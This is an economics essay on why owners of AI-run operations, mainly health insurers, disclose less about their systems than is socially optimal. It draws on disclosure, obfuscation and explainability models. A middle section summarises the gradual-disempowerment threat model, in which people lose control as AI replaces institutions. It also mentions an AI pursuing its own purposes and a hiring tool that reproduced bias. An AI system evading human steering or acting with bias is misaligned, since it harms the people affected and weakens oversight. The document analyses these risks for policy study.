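# Private and Social Returns to Making AI-Run Operations Understandable to Outsiders

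## Who gains when outsiders can understand an AI-run operation

Health insurers, like many other firms and public agencies, now use artificial intelligence (AI) for decisions that employees used to make. Sixteen US states surveyed 93 health insurers and found that 86 used AI, planned to use it or were looking into it (Humphreys 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). The share with AI in production was 62% for claims adjudication, where the insurer settles what to pay after treatment, and 29% for prior authorization, where it decides beforehand whether the plan will cover the treatment. Some of this use is not new, because the survey counted some decades-old statistical methods as AI. Patients often cannot tell how the insurer reached its decision, and job applicants, borrowers and people who claim benefits have the same problem with other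 organizations. Explaining decisions costs the operator money and may lose it an advantage, while much of the benefit goes to others, so economists would expect markets to supply too little explanation.

Suppose an insurer's AI system pays and refuses claims exactly as the insurer wishes, and keeps accurate records. It refuses to cover a patient's back operation. Who gains if people outside the company can see how it reached that decision?

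When an insurer explains how its AI decides prior authorization requests, the patient learns whether to appeal and which document was missing. Her surgeon stops sending requests that are bound to fail. A regulator can compare refusals across thousands of patients and may find a fault that no single patient could notice. Doctors seem to expect a benefit too, since the American Medical Association supports state rules that require more transparency from insurers that use AI on these requests, according to its chief executive in InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. A competing insurer can copy any clever parts of the system. The insurer itself gains a little trust, but it pays for the explanations and loses some appeals that nobody would otherwise have filed. It is quite possibly the only party that doesn't benefit overall, which gives it little reason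 to explain when the choice is its own.

### Terms

An *AI-run operation* is a process in a firm or agency, such as claims handling, pricing, hiring or benefit checks, in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions. Its *owner* is the firm or agency that runs the AI system and whose instructions the system follows. An *outsider* is anyone who is affected by the operation or oversees it but does not run it, such as a patient, regulator, court, journalist or researcher. *Legibility* is how much a given audience can find out about what an operation does, why, and with what results. *Opacity* is the lack of legibility, whether or not it is deliberate.

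Making an AI-run operation understandable to one audience may not make it understandable to another. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a survey of federal and state law by the health policy organisation KFF, describes two rules that show this. Utah requires insurers that use AI in these reviews to disclose that fact to the public, the state insurance department, their network of doctors and each enrollee. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the AI system itself at any time. Under the Utah rule alone, a patient knows that AI was involved but not why her request was denied. In Texas, the commissioner may know exactly why, but the patient won't unless the commissioner tells her.

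### Where opacity comes from

An operation can be opaque even when its owner is not hiding anything. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, separated three sources of opacity, and all three could apply to the insurer at once. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when the insurer has a written rule for back operations and will not show it. The second is the audience's lack of technical skill. Even if the insurer handed over its code, most patients and many regulators could not read it. The third is the scale of the system. A model that weighs thousands of inputs together may follow no rule that a person could state, so even the engineers who built it can only describe what it tends to do.

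Secrecy, technical illiteracy and scale each call for different remedies. A court order can defeat secrecy but doesn't help people who cannot read code. A human or machine translator can help those people, but not if the firm refuses to talk. Owners have some control over the opacity that comes from scale, even though nobody chose to make large models hard to follow. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the owner picks the model, that a simpler one often performs nearly as well, and that an owner can disclose the training data and the objective even when nobody can understand the model's inner workings. An insurer that says "the model is too complex to explain" may therefore be telling the truth about the model while withholding a good deal that it could explain.

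Operations could be hard for outsiders to understand before AI. Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York state legislature, told InsuranceNewsNet that many people already find their insurers' answers inscrutable.

### The arithmetic

The *private return* to legibility is the owner's gain minus the owner's costs, or b − c − l, where b is the benefit from customers' trust, c is the cost of explaining the operation, and l is the lost advantage, meaning whatever the owner was earning because others did not know how the operation worked.

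Private return = b − c − l

The *social return* is everyone's gains, including the owner's, minus everyone's costs. It adds e, the gain to outsiders, and t, the gain to rivals, and subtracts g, the harm from gaming or other misuse. *Gaming* means using knowledge of a decision rule to get an undeserved outcome.

Social return = private return + e + t − g

Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to publish its claims rules together with its refusal and error rates. Using invented figures in millions of dollars a year, let b = 2, c = 3 and l = 4. The private return is 2 − 3 − 4 = −5. Now let e = 8, t = 3 and g = 0. The social return is −5 + 8 + 3 − 0 = +6. Because its private return is negative, the insurer won't publish, even though publishing would leave people as a whole $6 million a year better off after counting the insurer's own loss.

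If the plan has 400,000 members, their gain of 8 million dollars comes to 20 dollars each, and 12.50 from each would cover the insurer's loss of 5 million. But a member who pays nothing can read the published rules just as well as one who paid, so each has a reason to wait for the others. In principle, the trust term b could also make publishing worthwhile for the insurer. Under ideal conditions, customers read silence as bad news and all but the worst sellers end up disclosing, which economists call unraveling. The example assumes that members react much more weakly than that.

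The term l is a real loss to the insurer but largely not a loss to society. When a patient wins an appeal that she would not otherwise have filed, the insurer's loss is her gain. When a rival copies a quicker way of sorting claims, the insurer's margin shrinks, but the rival saves the work of inventing it and premiums may fall. The owner counts only its own side of these transfers, where Cofone and Strandburg list liability, damage to reputation, loss of discretion and exposure to competitors. They also allow that if rivals can copy everything at once, fewer firms will bother to invent, which is the standard defence of trade secrecy. That cost belongs in t, which can be negative.

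The cost c may be smaller than owners suggest. Humphreys reports that, of the 84 insurers that answered the question in the state survey, 69 said they already document how accurate their models' outcomes are. Those firms already have the information, so for them c is the cost of checking it, wording it and dealing with the letters that follow.

### When silence is right

The analysis so far assumes g = 0, which is often false. If g = 9 and nothing else changes, the private return is still −5 but the social return drops to −3, so the insurer's silence is now the right outcome for society as well as for the insurer. With these numbers, the social return is negative when g is above 6.

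In health insurance, a large g might come from billing software. KFF notes that AI tools which write up patient visits can also help doctors and hospitals assign billing codes that pay more. If the insurer published exactly which combinations of codes go through without review, that software could steer claims toward them. Publishing a fraud screen would be worse. Publishing the rule for back operations would not create this problem. A patient who learns that the plan pays only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and then does the six weeks, has not gamed the rule, because she is now eligible. This fits Cofone and Strandburg's account, in which disclosure invites serious gaming only if the rule relies on an imperfect stand-in for what its owner wants to know, and if people can change that stand-in to their advantage, with little effort or expense, without changing what it stands for. One insurer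 can have some rules that meet this test and others that do not, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the system" should be public.

It also matters who sees the rules. If the insurer shows the gameable rules only to the state regulator, the gain to outsiders falls, say to 5, because patients now depend on the regulator to act. Rivals gain nothing, the insurer loses little of its advantage, and clinics have nothing to game. The table compares this option with the earlier ones, and its last row adds a case that matters later.

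| Case (invented figures) | b | c | l | e | t | g | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | −5 | +6 |
| Publish, and clinics game them | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | −5 | −3 |
| Show them to the regulator only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3 | +2 |
| Publish, with explanations that cost nothing to write | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | −2 | +9 |

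The owner prefers silence in every row. Insurers' behaviour fits this, at least loosely. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that state regulators planned a 2026 pilot of a tool for examining insurers' AI, and that industry trade groups criticised it heavily. The tool was still being drafted, so some of the criticism may have concerned its details.

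The insurer knows b, c and l fairly well, but nobody knows e, because it is spread across thousands of people. The insurer is also usually the best-informed judge of g, so it can quote a high figure for gaming and has a motive to do so. Cofone and Strandburg expect owners to overstate both that risk and the importance of trade secrecy. This seems a safe prediction, although any particular owner's estimate may still be right.

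### Why a faithful AI leaves the gap open

Neither sum depends on the AI disobeying anyone. *Intent alignment* means that an AI system tries to do what its owner wants. Much work on AI safety aims at it, because a system that pursued its own purposes would be a worse problem for an insurer than a dissatisfied regulator. But suppose the insurer has solved that problem completely and asks its system whether to publish the rules. A faithful system adds up b, c and l, gets −5, and recommends against publishing. If it drafts the refusal letters, it drafts them the way the insurer likes them. The gap between −5 and +6 existed before the insurer used AI, and it remains when the AI is faithful.

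AI lowers the cost of explaining, which helps, but the last row of the table shows that even with c at zero the private return is still −2, because l exceeds b. Lower costs close the gap only for owners whose main reason for silence was the expense. Patients also now use AI to write appeal letters, as KFF describes, which raises e, the value of an explanation to the person who receives it. This doesn't improve the owner's private return, and more well-argued appeals may well raise l.

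Cofone and Strandburg argue that automation moves discretion to the people who design or buy the system. Their example is Amazon, which trained a CV-screening tool on its own past hiring, and the tool reproduced the old bias against women. Bias that had entered through managers' individual decisions now entered through a single decision about training data, where applicants had even less chance of seeing it.

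*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) bears on whether serving each party faithfully produces a good result for all. The experiment compared one AI agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In all four settings, users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs, and the teams did worse. With the computing budget, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose members could message one another and 7% for a team that could not communicate.

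This result is suggestive but should not be given much weight, because the agents had no secrets to protect and much of the loss came from nobody taking charge of the priorities. Teams of four and eight overtook the single agent once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. Communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, teams without a message channel mostly did as well as teams with one, or better. The experiment does show that loyal agents can produce a poor joint outcome without any of them misbehaving, and that changing the rules around them may fix it.

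### Gradual drift, and an objection

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning from single firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff, which limits how badly either can treat them. AI that does the work more cheaply removes this dependence. Competition then pushes each firm and state to hand over more to AI, because those that hold back fall behind. People also become less able to steer institutions as they lose economic influence and understand less of what is going on. They stress that this can happen even while each AI system follows its own local instructions, because it requires only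 that people and institutions follow their immediate incentives.

They worry that automated government will be harder to oversee, because citizens and courts can question an official, but an AI system's decisions may be too complex to review meaningfully, or reviewable only with more AI. One remedy they propose is requiring AI systems, or their outputs, to be highly understandable to people. The insurer example suggests a further reason for concern. A claims clerk who dislikes a policy can refuse to apply it, resign, or call a journalist. A faithful AI does none of these things, so an insurer that replaces its clerks also removes a source of legibility that nobody had to pay for.

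Kulveit and colleagues' argument ends in a permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction. The insurer's −5 doesn't depend on that outcome, and it could hold even if the rest of their argument fails.

The argument that people could gradually lose control to AI may well fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse. They treat people as onlookers, he argues, although people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America, which struck over AI in 2023. He concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, which weakens the historical case. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that leaders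 with truthful AI advisers would let themselves drift into losing control. That is a fair point about leaders, but an adviser that tells an insurer's chief executive the truth does nothing for a patient with a bad back. The notes also treat power concentrated in a few hands as a much more likely danger.

Evidence from health insurance offers some support for Jedlička. Patients have brought class actions over algorithmic denials, partly because of the lack of transparency. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance to insurers on AI, according to KFF, and some states now forbid insurers to leave a denial to AI alone. Such pressure can directly change the owner's calculation. In the first row of the table, any penalty above 5 million for not publishing would make publishing the cheaper choice.

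But people need information to resist effectively. Jedlička himself observes that when companies lay people off, the actual cause matters less than whom the public blames. If patients cannot see how an insurer makes decisions, they may fight the wrong rule, or blame the software for a policy that the insurer's managers wrote. There is also pressure in the opposite direction. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, and KFF warns that this could remove protections for patients in claims review.

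## Models of voluntary disclosure

The insurer in the invented example could keep its claims rules private because its members hardly reacted to the silence. Economists have a strong argument that members should be suspicious of such silence, because a firm with good results has every reason to publish them. If that is right, almost every owner will explain its operation voluntarily, and the gap between private and social return will largely close without any law. This is the best theoretical case against the claim that markets supply too little legibility.

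### The unraveling argument

Sellers usually know more about their goods than buyers do. When they cannot prove quality, good and bad products sell at the same price, which economists call the lemons problem. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what changes when a seller can prove what he says. In his example, a seller knows exactly how many apples are in a box, while buyers can tell from its size only that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie.

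If a seller whose labels must be truthful leaves a sealed box of apples unlabeled, a buyer can infer that it is empty, because a seller with any apples would have earned more by saying so. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. In each case the buyer assumes the lowest number the label allows. The seller foresees this and writes down the true number.

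With many sellers, the same reasoning works from the top down. The best seller discloses to avoid getting the average price. That lowers the average quality of the sellers who are still silent, so the next best discloses too. This process, called unraveling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. In Grossman's version, the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so neither competition nor reputation keeps him honest. A law against lying is still enough to make him disclose, so a law requiring disclosure adds nothing.

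Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result using what he called a persuasion game. One party holds several pieces of data and chooses which to report to a decision maker. The two might be a salesman and a customer, or a regulated firm and its regulator, which is a case close to AI-run operations. The decision maker assumes that anything missing is very bad, so the other party's best reply is to report everything.

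The argument needs four conditions:

- The audience can verify the information. Anyone can count ten oranges in a box, but nobody can check a promise that a product "will make the buyer happy".
- Disclosure is free. The seller pays nothing to explain, and rivals learn nothing they can use against him.
- The audience notices silence. Buyers know that the seller has the information, and in Milgrom's model they can tell when he is holding some of it back.
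- The audience can act on its suspicion, by paying less or not buying.

Grossman and Milgrom each worked out what happens when one of the assumptions behind full disclosure fails. In Grossman's example, a doctor has made real contributions to the study of ulcers, but a patient might need four years of medical school to understand them, and simply claiming to be the best ulcer doctor in the world proves nothing. Grossman's solution is a guarantee tied to an outcome that everyone can observe. For example, a lawyer who cannot explain her record can charge $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses. Buyers then suspect any seller who offers less than a full guarantee, so even a monopolist offers one.

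An insurer with an inscrutable model could similarly pay members a fixed sum for every refusal that an independent doctor overturns. This would give them some assurance about the system without their knowing how it works. But Grossman assumes that buyers cannot influence the event that triggers the payment. Members can, because they decide whether to appeal, and a payment for each success would encourage them to appeal every refusal.

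Milgrom looked at an audience with limited attention. If the insurer has 20 measures of its claims system and its members will read only three, it reports its best three. Members who reason correctly are not fooled, but they can conclude only that the other 17 are no better than the weakest of the three they saw. Milgrom also found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports nothing useful and the buyer ignores whatever he reports. Milgrom set this equilibrium aside as unnatural because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise and relevant information, an assumption that is reasonable for someone buying apples but seems less safe for someone who receives forty pages about an algorithm.

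### When disclosure costs something

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway, so that sellers above some quality threshold disclose and the rest stay silent. The threshold rises with the cost (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

A small example shows why. Let quality be uniform on 0 to 1, so that every value between them is equally likely, and let buyers pay whatever quality they expect. Disclosure costs c. A seller of quality q who discloses takes home q − c. A silent seller gets the average quality of all the silent sellers. If everyone below a threshold q* is silent, that average is q*/2. The seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two:

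q* − c = q*/2, so q* = 2c

With c = 0.1 the threshold is 0.2, so the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and each receives 0.1. A seller of quality 0.15 would net only 0.05 by disclosing, so he stays silent. A seller of quality 0.3 would net 0.2, so he discloses. If c = 0, the threshold is 0 and unraveling is complete. Once c reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

Buyers in this example know that the silent sellers come from the bottom fifth and pay accordingly, so silence does not deceive them. But they cannot tell one bad seller from another. This may not matter much to a buyer who can avoid all of them, but it matters more to a regulator, who has to know which insurer's system is failing and how.

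Verrecchia (2001) surveys this literature in *Essays on Disclosure* and judges the most compelling cost to be the loss from revealing information that competitors can use. This loss is the term l in the insurer's sum, so c in the threshold formula must cover both the expense of explaining and the lost advantage.

Verrecchia also describes how sellers may stay silent even when disclosure is free, if buyers are unsure whether a seller has any information to disclose. In the example, set the cost to zero and suppose that half the sellers have never measured their quality. If buyers correctly weigh the chance that a silent seller is hiding something against the chance that it has nothing to report, the silent price settles at about 0.41, and every informed seller with quality below that level stays silent. About 71% of all sellers are then silent. Those with bad results benefit because buyers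 can't tell them apart from sellers who never measured. A duty to report findings can also discourage people from looking for them.

### Too much disclosure, or too little

In the simplest version of the example, disclosure costs lead to too much disclosure rather than too little. The table compares what sellers take home when nobody can disclose with what they take home when disclosure is possible and costs 0.1.

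| Seller's quality | Nobody can disclose | Disclosure costs 0.1 | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Stays silent |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Discloses |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Discloses |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Discloses |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Discloses |
| Average of all sellers | 0.50 | 0.42 | 80% disclose |

In both cases, buyers pay 0.5 on average for something worth 0.5 on average. The only real change is that four in five sellers spend 0.1 on disclosure, which wastes an average of 0.08 per seller. A seller of quality 0.5 pays to prove that he is average because buyers would otherwise take him for one of the worst. Every seller of quality below 0.6 would prefer disclosure to be impossible.

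The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can be worth a lot to the person who has it and nothing to society, if its only effect is to transfer money between people. Boyan Jovanovic applied this to sellers in 1982 and concluded that they disclose more than they should when disclosure is costly. Verrecchia adds that firms would often do better to commit to a disclosure policy before they know their results. In the example, sellers who did not yet know their quality would all agree to stay silent, because each could then expect 0.5 instead of 0.42. Some kinds of competition favour a commitment to full disclosure instead.

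The result depends on the assumption that nobody does anything useful with the information. If each disclosure is instead worth 0.15 to outsiders, for example because a published error rate lets patients appeal and regulators find faults, and costs 0.1, then it adds 0.05 to the social return and every seller should disclose. The lowest fifth still don't, because the price doesn't reflect outsiders' gains. The total gain is therefore 0.04 per seller instead of 0.05.

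That shortfall is small, but it grows quickly with the cost. If disclosure costs 0.4 and is worth 0.6 to outsiders, the ratio of gain to cost is the same, but only a fifth of sellers disclose and society gets only a fifth of the possible gain. At a cost of c, the market captures a share 1 − 2c of that gain. The example probably also overstates how well the market does, because it treats every disclosure as equally valuable. Outsiders are likely to gain most from seeing the worst operations, and those are the ones that don't disclose.

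The model doesn't determine whether there is too much disclosure or too little. That depends on whether outsiders gain less or more than disclosure costs, and sellers make the same choice whether the gain is 0, 0.05 or 0.15. For claims systems, benefit checks and hiring tools, the gain seems likely to exceed the cost, because the information can change decisions about people's treatment and income. This is an empirical judgment, though, and doesn't follow from the model.

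### Disclosures about other firms

A firm's disclosure benefits people who are dealing with other firms. *Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models this effect in financial markets. Investors who want to value one company learn from the accounts of others like it. A banker pricing new shares, for example, looks at similar companies already on the market. As Pfleiderer put it in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else." Companies therefore produce too little information.

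The same could happen with AI-run operations. Suppose two insurers buy claims software from the same vendor, so one insurer's error rates are evidence about the other's. In this invented example, publishing a report costs $4 million. The first insurer to publish gains trust worth $5 million, and the other gains $3 million without publishing. If the other insurer then published too, it would gain another $3 million and the first insurer another $2 million.

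If the first insurer publishes, it comes out ahead by 1. The second would then gain 3 from publishing at a cost of 4, so it stays silent, although its report would have created 5 in total. It ends up better off than the first, because it has 3 and spent nothing. Each therefore prefers to wait for the other, and possibly neither will publish.

Having more firms may not leave outsiders better informed. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosure is costly, one party's disclosure can reduce another's incentive to disclose, so the audience can end up worse informed with more parties than with fewer. When concealment is costly instead, each party's disclosure can encourage the others to disclose. This is an argument for penalties for concealment, which could lead firms to disclose in response to one another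 when a subsidy for publishing might not.

Admati and Pfleiderer find that voluntary disclosure is often socially inefficient, but that subsidies and minimum precision rules each improve welfare only in some cases, and neither tool is always better. This is partly because the right amount of disclosure can jump when costs change slightly or firms become a little more alike. Admati and Pfleiderer thought a uniform rule across industries or countries was unlikely to work and could do more harm than no rule. A regulator who applied one explanation standard to fraud screens, hiring tools and prior authorization would be taking that risk.

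### A model in which mandated explanations do harm

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, deal with AI directly. They model two firms that sell a service run by AI, such as lending, and a regulator who can require the firms to explain each decision. A customer's satisfaction is

V + θq − p − m(1 − s)d

V is the basic value of the service, q its quality, θ how much this customer cares about quality, and p the price. The last term is the customer's annoyance at a poor explanation. The level of explanation, s, runs from 0 to 1. A lender with a low s might tell a rejected applicant how two of eight application features affected the score, while one with a higher s might cover six. The distance between the firm's style of explanation and the one this customer would find helpful is d, and m is how much that mismatch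 bothers people. The firms decide whether to explain, then choose quality, which costs βq², and finally set prices.

Price competition causes the trouble. Suppose the two firms use different explanation methods. Each can charge more to the customers whose cases its own method explains better than its rival's does. As s rises, the rival's explanations become good enough for everyone, and this advantage shrinks. When explanations are what divides the customers, each firm's price is m(1 − s). At full explanation (s = 1) the price is zero, but each firm has already paid for its quality. Both lose money and leave the market, leaving customers without service.

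Full explanation is harmful in only some versions of the model. Where customers care much more about quality than about explanations, mandated explanations do not change prices or profits, and firms are willing to provide them anyway. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that a mandate at a well-chosen level generally leaves society at least as well off as an optional standard.

The harmful region is also small. If β and m both equal 1, each firm's profit is (1 − s)/2 − 1/144, which is 0.49 with no explanations, 0.24 at s = 0.5, and negative only when s passes about 0.986. Up to that point, more explanation raises total welfare. Unregulated firms choose s = 1 − 1/(36βm), which is about 0.97 with these numbers. It is interesting that they hide something even though explaining is free, but a regulator in this model is choosing between 97% and almost 99%.

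The case in which both firms use the same method is more restrictive. With the same numbers, no equilibrium exists if the mandate is above about 0.44. Mohammadi and colleagues treat this as harm, but more accurately, the model makes no prediction about what firms will do above that level.

The findings also depend on some strong assumptions:

- Explanations cost nothing to produce, and no rival or applicant can exploit them. Mohammadi and colleagues knew of no evidence that explanations had led to copying or attacks, so they left both out.
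- Customers see quality and price before they buy. An explanation is therefore something pleasant to receive. It is not evidence about whether the lender's system is any good.
- Every customer buys from one of exactly two firms, as long as the firms stay in business.
- Nobody outside the market gains from an explanation. There is no journalist, court or researcher in the model.

In this model, c, l and g from the insurer's sum are zero, and so is any gain to people who are not customers. The model is therefore of little use for judging whether outsiders get too little explanation. It does show that firms can compete by explaining themselves in different ways. A rule that makes all explanations equally complete may weaken that competition, which is another reason for Admati and Pfleiderer's caution about uniform rules.

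### Which conditions fail for AI-run operations

Free disclosure is the easiest of the four conditions to reject, because an owner who explains a system usually reveals something that rivals, claimants or lawyers can use. But if verification, notice and the power to act held, this cost would only move the quality threshold above which owners disclose. Outsiders would still see most operations and would know that the hidden ones were the worst.

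People affected by an AI-run operation have trouble verifying claims about it because they see only single decisions. A patient whose insurer refuses her back operation doesn't know whether a better system would have approved it, so she can't easily check the insurer's claim that it refuses only unnecessary care. An outside auditor could check some claims, such as those about the share of refusals that doctors later reverse. Without an auditor, a bad insurer can make the same claims as a good one, and buyers have no reason to pay more for either.

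Outsiders also often fail to notice when an owner withholds information. They would have to know what information exists, and most people don't know which tests an insurer runs. Owners can also disclose only part of what they know. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, point out that AI suppliers can feature the benchmarks on which they do well and say little about limitations or safety risks. A model card, the short document in which a developer describes a model, can be selective in the same way. Milgrom's seller likewise reports only his best three measures, but the reader of a model card may not know there were 20. An owner can also make the information too complex for outsiders to understand easily.

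Food labelling gives some evidence that audiences are not suspicious enough of missing information. Erlei and colleagues report that when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of better products use them and makers of worse ones often don't, which fits the theory. But making labels mandatory then shifts demand, which would be unlikely if shoppers had already treated a missing label as bad news. People in laboratory experiments also tend to be too trusting when others don't disclose information.

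Some owners can plausibly say that they don't know. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still limited understanding of how choices made in building a general-purpose model affect fairness when somebody later uses it. Owners who do know can therefore claim ignorance too. That claim is less plausible from health insurers, most of whom told state regulators that they already document their models' accuracy.

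The power to act is probably the condition that fails most often. Grossman's seller discloses because suspicious buyers would otherwise pay less, but many of the people affected by AI-run operations are not buyers. A job applicant doesn't pay for the screening tool, and a benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a different agency. The employer who buys the tool may accept one that rejects good applicants, as long as it is quick. Raman and colleagues note that transparency may not prevent harm if the people affected cannot get redress.

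Even when the audience has power, Grossman's full-disclosure result requires its members to agree on what counts as good news. All buyers in his model are identical, so they rank the boxes in the same order. An insurer has several audiences that rank the same fact differently. Shareholders, unlike patients, may welcome a system that refuses more claims. When such an insurer stays silent, its audiences have no single worst case to assume.

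Unraveling is most likely when one audience meets all the conditions, and a regulator can come close to meeting them. The Texas insurance commissioner, for example, can inspect an insurer to verify what it reports. If she sends every insurer the same questions, she will notice a blank answer. If the law lets her treat a blank as the worst possible answer, an insurer with decent results will want to fill it in. She could get the information this way even if no patient asked for it.

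## Deliberate complexity in models and in market data

In the models of voluntary disclosure, an owner either reveals a fact or keeps quiet. Real owners can also reveal the fact in a form that takes more time or effort to find or understand, which economists call *obfuscation*. For example, a bank can list every fee it charges and still leave customers unsure what an account will cost them.

Deliberate complexity can benefit a whole industry, because when offers are hard to compare, people compare fewer of them and every seller can charge more. But firms that could agree to confuse their customers could simply agree to raise prices, and the industry-wide benefit doesn't explain why one firm would annoy its own customers without such an agreement. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, built a model in which each firm, acting alone, gains from wasting shoppers'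 time.

### How one firm gains from delay

Several firms sell the same product. Some shoppers see every price for free, perhaps because they enjoy shopping or have a tool that firms cannot slow down. The rest have to visit firms one at a time, which takes time. Each firm chooses its price and how long a visitor needs to find it. It might put more web pages before the final total, have its sales staff talk longer before quoting a price, or write a complicated fee schedule. Shoppers discover how slow a firm is only by visiting it, so a slow firm doesn't lose any first visits.

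The model needs one unusual assumption, that shopping becomes more unpleasant the longer people have already spent on it. After an hour at the first firm, half an hour at the second feels slightly worse than it would have at the start. A very small effect is enough for the main result.

An invented case shows the mechanism. Two firms sell something that is worth $100 to every shopper and costs nothing to make. Half the shoppers see both prices. Suppose first that firms cannot add delay, and that a second visit costs a shopper time worth s dollars. If both firms charged the same price, either could win all the informed shoppers by charging slightly less, so each firm keeps the other guessing by varying its price. This is stable only if a firm earns the same at every price it uses. Let T be the highest price in use and F(p) the chance that the other firm charges less than p. A firm that charges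 p sells to a quarter of all shoppers, who came to it first and look no further, and also to the informed half if it is the cheaper firm:

p × [¼ + ½(1 − F(p))] = ¼T

This gives F(p) = 1.5 − 0.5T/p, so prices run from T/3 to T and average about 0.55T. A shopper who is quoted the top price expects to save 0.45T by trying the other firm. She stays only if that saving is no more than s, which limits T to about 2.2s. If s is $9, the top price is $20 and the average is $11.

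Now suppose firms can add delay. A firm at the top of the range raises its price from $20 to $20.50 and keeps its visitors a little longer, so that a second visit would cost them $9.50 instead of $9. Their expected saving from leaving also rises to $9.50, so they still buy. The firm loses no informed shoppers, because it had none at the top price. Raising the price alone would have driven its visitors away, and adding delay alone would have earned it nothing more. Ellison and Wolitzky call the combination a double deviation. It is profitable whenever the top price is below the monopoly price, which is $100 in the invented case, so no lower top price can last.

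A shopper who sees a price of $100 would expect to save $45 by leaving, so for her to stay, a second visit must cost her at least that much. One slow firm tires her only slightly, so most of that cost comes from her correct belief that the other firm will be slow too.

| Can firms add delay? | Cost of a second visit before added delay | Cost that firms add | Average price | Top price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
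| No | $9 | none | $11 | $20 |
| No | $1 | none | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| Yes | $9 | at least $36 | $55 | $100 |
| Yes | $1 | at least $44 | $55 | $100 |

The table also shows that if firms cannot add delay, technology that cuts the cost of a visit from $9 to $1 lowers the average price by almost 90%. If they can, they add back the time that shoppers saved, and prices stay the same. Ellison and Wolitzky doubt that real markets go this far, but the result suggests that better search tools, or AI that reads contracts, may not be enough to make owners understandable. Tools that firms cannot slow down do help, because a larger share of informed shoppers lowers prices for everyone, although firms then add more delay for the rest.

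Obfuscation also hurts informed shoppers, even though they face no delay themselves. In the example with s at $9, they pay an average of $9 when firms cannot add delay and $45 when firms can, because the firms then compete less.

### Where the model stops working

In this version of the model, delay costs the firm nothing. That fits a bank that doesn't post its fees, but not a mattress maker that prints a different model name for every shop. When delay costs the firm something, the highest price can be below the monopoly level. The firms with the lowest prices add no delay, and the firm with the highest price adds the most.

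Ellison and Wolitzky also tried a version without the fatigue assumption. If shoppers do not know how long it normally takes to get a price, a slow first firm makes them think every firm is slow. A homeowner who has spent weeks getting one builder's estimate may well not ask for another. Firms then tend to add more delay than is needed to keep shoppers from looking further. This lowers prices, but shoppers are still worse off because they waste so much time.

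In this model, firms obfuscate because they compete. A monopolist has no reason to, because its visitors have no other firm to try. A state benefits agency has no competitors, so this mechanism cannot explain why its system is hard to understand. The mechanism fits insurers, lenders and online retailers much better.

Ellison and Wolitzky describe several other explanations of why firms complicate their offers. In Carlin (2009), shoppers react to how complicated the whole market is, so one firm's complexity discourages them from comparing any firms. In Gabaix and Laibson (2006), some customers are irrational, and firms exploit them through add-on charges. In Spiegler (2006), customers judge a product on only one of its many features, so firms make some features attractive and others poor, and do so more as the number of competitors grows. These accounts differ on what mistake customers make,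 if any, but in each of them a firm finds it worthwhile to be hard to compare.

### Evidence from markets

The best-known market evidence comes from Pricewatch, a price-comparison website for computer parts. *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment* summarises Ellison and Ellison's 2009 study of memory modules sold there. Sellers listed a low-grade module at a very low price, about $50 in one case. A shopper who clicked on it reached a page that described the module unflatteringly and offered a better one for $15 more and a better one still for $25 more. The middle module cost the retailer only a dollar or two more than the cheap one.

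Ellison and Ellison estimated that when a seller raised the price of its low-grade module by 1%, its sales of that module fell by 25%. A firm that sold only the low-grade module could hardly have covered its other costs. Customers were much less sensitive to the prices of the better modules. When the price of the low-grade module fell, sales of the better ones rose, because the low price drew people to the site and some of them upgraded.

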